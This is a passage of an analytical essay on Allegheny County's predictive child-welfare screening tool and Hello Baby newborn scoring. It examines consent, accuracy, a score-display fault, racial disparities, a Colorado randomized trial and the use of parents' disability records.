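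The county has a partial reply to the worry about feedback. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Response to Independent Reviews* (2020), answering a similar concern about the county's later model, cited a 2017 paper by Drake, Jonson-Reid and Kim as evidence that any "surveillance effects" are "empirically trivial". Such effects occur when families in contact with services are reported more often because more people are watching them. If the effects are small, past contact distorts the records less than critics fear, but this doesn't address whether an investigation is coercive.

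### What happened to the consent argument

Dare and Gambrill's remarks on consent gave critics a standard to hold the county to. The two had counted it in the tool's favor that the county would score families only after a hotline call, not at birth. Eubanks then reported a September 2017 email in which Erin Dalton, Cherna's deputy, described a possible second model that would run every day or week on all the county's newborns. Wexler asked whether such a model would be "inherently unethical". According to NCCPR, Cherna answered by promising to use the scores only to find the families most in need of help. Wexler replied that Cherna's successors might not keep that promise.

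Dare and Gambrill argued that the ordinary rule about consent would apply to scoring newborns, so the county would have to ask parents or find some other justification. They did not say that such scoring is always wrong, and Dare had approved a New Zealand model that scored young children without any allegation against their parents, on condition that the parents could refuse what followed. In a statement that NCCPR quotes, the California Department of Social Services went further, calling the scoring of a whole population in this way "unethical" and a violation of families' privacy.

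The county went ahead, and according to Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Hello Baby*, the full program began in the summer of 2020. It offers some support to every family with a new baby and more intensive help to those the model ranks at highest risk. All the services are voluntary, but the county uses families' data to score them unless the parents opt out. Hospital staff give parents a handout that explains how to opt out, and the county later mails the same information to their homes.

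The county commissioned new reviews for this program from Veale, then at University College London, and Deborah Daro of Chapin Hall, a research center at the University of Chicago. Wexler expected little from either review and called Daro an "ideological soulmate" of Putnam-Hornstein, who helped design both models. The claim about Daro is hard to assess. A more concrete problem is that by September 2020 the county intended to hire Chapin Hall and the Urban Institute to evaluate the program Daro had reviewed. But both reviewers were more critical than one would expect from Wexler's account of hand-picked experts, as he partly acknowledged.

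Daro questioned the opt-out arrangement, which she called "passive consent". She wrote that passive consent is appropriate only if the risk to participants is minimal and getting written approval is impractical. She also asked whether an institutional review board, a committee that checks research for harm to its subjects, had approved the arrangement. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services replied that it had no such board, and that passive consent covered only the running of the model, "which commits clients to nothing". The department did not explain why staff who already handed parents a leaflet could not also ask for a signature.

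The county's reply also does not address Dare and Gambrill's concern about using people's records for a purpose they had not agreed to, because that has already happened by the time a parent declines a home visit. Nor does it mention their earlier remark about births. The county did help with consent by keeping other ways into the program. Under the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Hello Baby Methodology* (2020), parents can refer themselves or be referred by doctors and midwives, so a family can refuse the score and still get the help. Veale had asked for a second route, partly because a family's place in the program would otherwise reveal its score.

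Veale also saw a difficulty in the county's planned randomized trial, in which 110 high-risk babies a year would get only the standard services so that researchers could measure what the extra help achieved. Veale pointed out that New Zealand had shelved a project involving some of the same researchers over a similar problem. According to Bukowitz and O'Loughlin's *Governing by the Algorithm* (2022), the minister, Anne Tolley, objected to a planned two-year observational study of the model's predictions, saying that the children were not "lab rats". Yet Dare and Gambrill's approval depended partly on the help working, which is difficult to establish without a comparison group. Veale suggested using families at hospitals outside the program for comparison instead. The county eventually answered that its evaluators would balance rigor against the duty to serve as many families as funding allowed.

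His main worry was what he called function creep, where officials might later use a system for purposes nobody had approved. He recommended a binding public pledge never to use the scores to start an investigation, and he wanted the county to delete scores it no longer needed. Wexler thought even the pledge was too weak. He predicted that after the next notorious death of a child, politicians would proudly open the scores to investigators.

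The county promised that the model's output would "never be used" in decisions about whom to investigate. It also kept the scores out of the system that service providers use, but said it would permanently keep the databases behind the scores for research and validation. It referred the idea of making the promise binding to a new Pittsburgh task force on public algorithms, which included the department.

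## Has the tool proved as accurate and fair as the review expected?

Dare and Gambrill approved the AFST on the premise that it would make fewer mistakes than hotline staff working alone. In August 2018, the Allegheny County Department of Human Services reported a figure of 70 percent for the tool. This is an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.70, which measures how well the tool ranks cases, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. According to a footnote, the county's earlier figure was too high because of problems with how "the data was split".

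Developers normally build a model on one part of the records and test it on the rest. If siblings from one referral are in both parts, for example, the model is tested on families whose outcomes helped to build it, and its score comes out too high. In the same document, the county forecast a score of 0.80 for the next version and called it "better than digital mammography in asymptomatic women", but that version scored 0.76.

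The reviewers' premise was that the AFST would do better than the alternatives. An AUC doesn't test this by itself, because it measures only how well one model ranks families. There is good evidence that such models do better than checklists. In a 2024 research summary, the Allegheny County Department of Human Services describes a California study, led by Putnam-Hornstein, that compared a similar model with the state's existing risk checklist. Of the 7 percent of children whom the model rated at highest risk, 74.9 percent went into foster care, compared with 50.3 percent of an equally large group picked out by the checklist. But Allegheny County had no checklist before the AFST, so the relevant comparison there is with staff judgment.

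In *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (2022), Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, a team based mainly at Carnegie Mellon University, compared the decisions of staff using the tool with a rule of investigating every child with a high score. In their first analysis, the rule was right for 51.0 percent of children and staff for 46.5 percent, judged by the outcomes the tool predicts. The county then sent them new data and advised them to select the referrals differently. In the second analysis, the rule was right for 48.4 percent and staff for 50.4 percent. They concluded that they could not say which was more accurate. Neither result tests Dare and Gambrill's premise directly, because these staff already had the scores.

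### When the scores were wrong

The county confirmed to the Associated Press that for more than two years a technical fault had sometimes caused the tool to show staff the wrong score. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, traced the fault mainly to database queries that wrongly returned zeros for some of the model's inputs. Most of the scores shown were still right or nearly right. The researchers used the fault to study what screeners do when the tool miscalculates a family's score, which nobody could ethically have tested on purpose.

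Researchers looked at 11,802 referrals from before and after the tool's launch and calculated the scores the model should have given. Staff investigated 66 percent of the referrals labeled "mandatory", but 57 percent of those given that label by mistake. Staff were better at noticing when a score was too low. Among referrals with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60 percent of those that should have scored higher and about 30 percent of the others. Investigators, who did not see the scores, then accepted more than half of the underscored referrals for services, compared with 15 percent of the others.

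De-Arteaga and colleagues think it helped that screeners could still open the original records and had learned the job without a score. They ask whether people hired after the launch would do as well. Their results support Dare and Gambrill's condition that experienced staff must be able to use their own judgment. The results are less reassuring for families mistakenly labelled "mandatory", since staff investigated more than half of them. Some of those families would have scored just below the threshold, and staff might have investigated them anyway.

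The same study offers a rough test of whether decisions improved. Before the tool was introduced, investigators accepted 18 percent of investigated referrals for services and turned away 63 percent. Afterward they accepted 21 percent and turned away 56 percent, and the rest joined cases that were already open. This is a modest change in the direction the reviewers expected, but a simple comparison of two periods cannot establish that the tool caused it.

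### Unequal scores and the racial gap

The Carnegie Mellon team focused mainly on race. The table shows their corrected figures for referrals that staff were free to screen out between January 2015 and mid-2018, a period that includes the tool's launch in August 2016.

| | Black children | White children | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score high enough for the "mandatory" label | 32.5% | 20.8% | 11.7 |
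| Investigated if staff had followed every high score | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |
| Investigated by staff before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |
| Investigated by staff using the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |

The model scored Black children much higher, but the gap in investigations did not widen. Stapleton and colleagues emphasize that staff often departed from the scores, which kept the gap far smaller than an automatic rule would have. Another reason is that staff already treated high-risk families unequally before the tool. Suppose the model gives the "mandatory" label to 30 of every 100 Black children and 20 of every 100 white children. Without the tool, staff would have investigated 21 of those 30 Black children and 10 of those 20 white children. If the label leads staff to investigate 80 percent of the labeled children in each group, the numbers rise to 24 and 16. That adds three Black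 children and six white children, so the gap falls from 11 children to 8.

When the Associated Press reported the findings in April 2022, Erin Dalton, by then the department's director, called the research a "hypothetical scenario" far removed from how the county used the tool. That is a fair description of the automatic rule, which would also have investigated more children overall than staff did, but not of the "mandatory" figures, which are the model's scores for real families, corrected for the fault. The county itself had reported in 2018 that 47 percent of Black children and 39 percent of white children had scored 15 or more.

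The county also gave the Associated Press an unpublished analysis by the developers, which found "no statistically significant effect of the algorithm on this disparity". At that point the critics and the developers more or less agreed that the tool had neither widened the gap in investigations nor clearly narrowed it. Kath Xu, a lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), asked whether a tool that cost more than a million dollars and left disparities "essentially level" was a good use of the county's money.

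### The developers' later study

The county commissioned Jeremy Goldhaber-Fiebert and Lea Prince of Stanford University to evaluate the first version of the tool, and they reported in 2019. They examined whether existing trends changed in the 17 months after the launch. According to Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, the evaluation had limited power to detect effects but suggested that screening had become more accurate, particularly for white children. The Associated Press reported that it also suggested a modest effect on some disparities.

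Rittenhouse and colleagues published a larger study in July 2026. Two of its three authors, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, built the AFST. They disclose that they still work with the county on other projects and have interests in a data analytics company. The study's conclusion is more favorable than that of the developers' unpublished analysis.

They used county records from 2010 to 2020 to analyze 79,725 neglect referrals made before October 2019. They compared the share of referrals involving Black children that staff investigated with the share for referrals involving white children but no Black children, before and after the tool's launch. If the two shares would otherwise have moved in parallel, a change in the gap between them is the tool's effect. The gap shrank by 3.3 percentage points, from 10.9 before the launch. Among referrals with the same score and similar circumstances,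 it shrank by 3.1 points, from 6.4.

The gap shrank most among referrals scoring 18 to 20, by 6.0 points, or about two-thirds. This fits the explanation that the default makes staff treat high-scoring families more evenly. Across all referrals, the gap fell sharply in the year of the launch but then widened again, and the improvement lasted only among high-scoring referrals.

When the AFST went live, the county also made field screens compulsory for fewer children, although the study reports no known related change in screening that coincided with the launch. The evidence that had reassured Dare and Gambrill suggests that fewer compulsory field screens would have widened the gap, so this change probably does not explain why it narrowed. However, the study measures the combined effect of the tool and the new rules.

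To help separate the tool's effect on removals from other trends, Rittenhouse and colleagues added a comparison group of referrals alleging abuse, which staff must investigate whatever the score. They estimated that the racial gap in removals within three months shrank by 1.7 points, or about half. The estimate is statistically significant only at the 10 percent level, weaker than the usual standard of 5 percent.

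The gap can narrow because staff investigate more high-risk white families, even if no fewer Black families lose their children, and the authors' error figures suggest that this happened. They count a false negative when staff screen out a referral and a child is removed within six months, and a false positive when staff investigate and no removal follows in that time. False negatives fell by 22 percent for white children and 11 percent for Black children. False positives fell by 4 percent for both groups.

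These are improvements for both groups, as the review had predicted, but the gap between the groups hardly changed. Before the tool, 42.8 percent of referrals involving Black children and 37.0 percent of those involving white children led to an investigation without a removal. Afterward the figures were 41.2 and 35.6 percent, so the gap narrowed from 5.8 percentage points to 5.6. On another measure, which counts an investigation as a false positive if it confirms none of the allegations, the gap fell from 3.1 points to 2.4.

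Using removals to count errors also revives the dispute over proxy outcomes. If a court wrongly removes a child, the investigation counts as a success, and if a child suffers at home without being removed, screening out the referral counts as correct. The authors reply that the tool probably hasn't changed how often removals are mistaken, so the trend over time is still informative. That is reasonable, since investigators don't see the scores, but it supports the claim that errors fell more than it supports any claim about how many remain.

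They go further and argue that the tool probably improved children's welfare. But investigations without a removal increased among high-scoring families. They think finding more children in danger outweighs this, but concede that "we do not know the costs and benefits of investigation". Their conclusion therefore depends on much the same assumption as Dare and Gambrill's argument about race, that investigations generally do more good than harm.

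### Why the result changed

An early draft of the study, *Algorithms, Humans and Racial Disparities in Child Protective Services* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2022), reported no significant effect on the overall screening gap, in nearly the same words the Associated Press had quoted. It found a large effect only for scores of 19 and 20. The draft used referrals from 2015 to 2020, so only 19 months of its data came from before the launch, whereas the published article's data go back to 2010.

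The longer record probably explains much of the difference. It makes the estimate more precise and gives less weight to the months just before the launch, when the gap was unusually small. The draft also included later referrals, made after the overall gap had begun to widen again. None of this makes the published result wrong, and a longer baseline is generally better, but the result does depend on which years the analysis includes.

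The estimated size of the effect has also changed from draft to draft. In 2024 the Allegheny County Department of Human Services announced that "the AFST is reducing, not increasing, racial disparities." It cited a 2023 draft in which the tool had cut the screening gap among the highest-risk referrals by 83 percent, but the published figure is 65 percent.

The study also provides little evidence about how the tool works today. The third version, the latest that Rittenhouse and colleagues name, came into use in July 2019, about three months before their data end. Since October 2019, the county has also recommended screening out referrals that score 12 or less if every child is at least seven. The study's data can't show how that rule has affected the racial gap or how many children in danger it has missed.

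### A trial in Colorado

A randomized trial avoids most of these problems because families are chosen at random to get a score. Grimon and Mills ran one in a large Colorado county with a similar tool from Vaithianathan's research center, and reported it in *Better Together?* (2026). Between November 2020 and March 2022, 4,681 children entered the trial. The teams deciding whom to investigate could see scores for only some households, and they did not have to follow them.

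The researchers measured harm with hospital records, which do not depend on the agency's decisions in the way removals do. Children whose scores were available had 21 percent fewer hospital admissions for injuries, although the evidence for this result is fairly weak (p = 0.068). A broader index of hospital visits associated with maltreatment also improved by a statistically significant amount. These results are the best evidence so far for the review's central expectation that a score can help staff protect children, but they come from a different tool in another county.

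The trial provides less evidence about race, because only 170 of the children were Black. Staff investigated low-scoring Black children far less often when they could see the score, but the estimate of the overall effect on Black children was too imprecise to show much. Earlier drafts of the paper also reported a highly significant reduction in differences in harm between groups. Grimon and Mills later found an error in the statistical test, and the reductions are no longer distinguishable from chance. The county's 2024 summary relied on one of those drafts.

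The trial also raises a question about the AFST's default. Staff in Colorado did not investigate high-scoring children more often when they could see the scores. Instead, they seem to have spent less effort piecing together family history and more on what the caller was reporting. Grimon and Mills estimate that forcing staff to investigate above a certain score would probably have done worse than letting them decide. But in Allegheny County, the default seems to account for much of the narrowing in the racial gap. The default may therefore make treatment more equal while sending some investigators to the wrong homes.

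### Parents with disabilities

The developers left race out of the model but included data on disability. Ho and Burke (2023), in *An AI algorithm designed for child welfare*, reported for the Associated Press that the AFST had at times used records of Supplemental Security Income, a federal payment to disabled people on low incomes, and diagnoses such as schizophrenia and mood disorders. This is a more direct problem than disparate impact because such records identify disability itself.

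The ACLU and the Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG) argued in a 2023 audit of the tool, *The Devil Is in the Details*, that choices in its design were really policy decisions. HRDAG (2023) warned that the tool might flag parents with disabilities forever. The MacArthur Foundation, which funds both groups, lists the audit's other objections as "risk by association", the collection of too much data, and the lack of any way to amend past data. The objection about association fits how the tool works, since a family's score depends on the records of everyone in the referral.

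In its 2018 FAQ, the county answered the worry about permanence by saying that a score changes as the underlying data change and that old reports eventually disappear. That answer helps a parent whose circumstances improve, but not one with a lifelong condition. It has also become weaker because, as Rittenhouse and colleagues note, Pennsylvania changed its law in 2018 to let counties keep records that the state deletes from its own database.

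The best-known case is that of Lauren and Andrew Hackney. Ho and Burke's *Not magic* reports that the couple's eight-month-old daughter spent two weeks in a Pittsburgh hospital, weak from dehydration. She was recovering when child welfare officials came to take her into care. According to ABA Journal's *Does artificial intelligence discriminate in child neglect case assessments?*, Lauren has an attention disorder that can affect her memory, and Andrew has lasting damage from a stroke. The couple wondered whether their disabilities had influenced the decision, and they and their lawyer, Robin Frank, came to suspect the AFST.

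The Hackneys may be right that disability counted against them, but the removal alone cannot show that the score did. A baby in hospital with severe dehydration might well have prompted an investigation without any tool. The county does not tell families their scores, and neither investigators nor judges see them. This protects the investigation from bias, but it also prevents parents like the Hackneys from finding out whether they have grounds for complaint.

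Frank filed a complaint with the US Justice Department in October 2022 for a client with an intellectual disability who was trying to get his daughter back from foster care. It was one of several complaints that autumn, and two people told Ho and Burke that the department's civil rights lawyers had urged them to file. By March 2023 the department was investigating whether the county's use of the algorithm discriminated against people with disabilities "or other protected groups", according to the Associated Press story published by Beaver County Radio.

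The county defended the disability data by saying it "is predictive of the outcomes". The county added that parents with disabilities might need more support, and that it had removed some of the data in past updates. Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan deferred to the county's answers. Traci LaLiberte, who studies child welfare and disability at the University of Minnesota, objected to assessing people on what they cannot change about themselves rather than on how they behave as parents.

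Predictive power is a weak reason to use disability data when the outcome being predicted is removal. LaLiberte's research found that the child welfare system affects disabled parents disproportionately. If courts and caseworkers remove their children too readily, disability will predict removal partly because of that, and a model that uses it will direct more investigators to the same families. An accurate model may not need the data either. The Colorado tool left out disability and race, and Grimon and Mills put its AUC at 0.76, the same figure the developers reported for the AFST's second version. However, the Colorado tool was trained on far more past referrals, which may have made up for the missing information.
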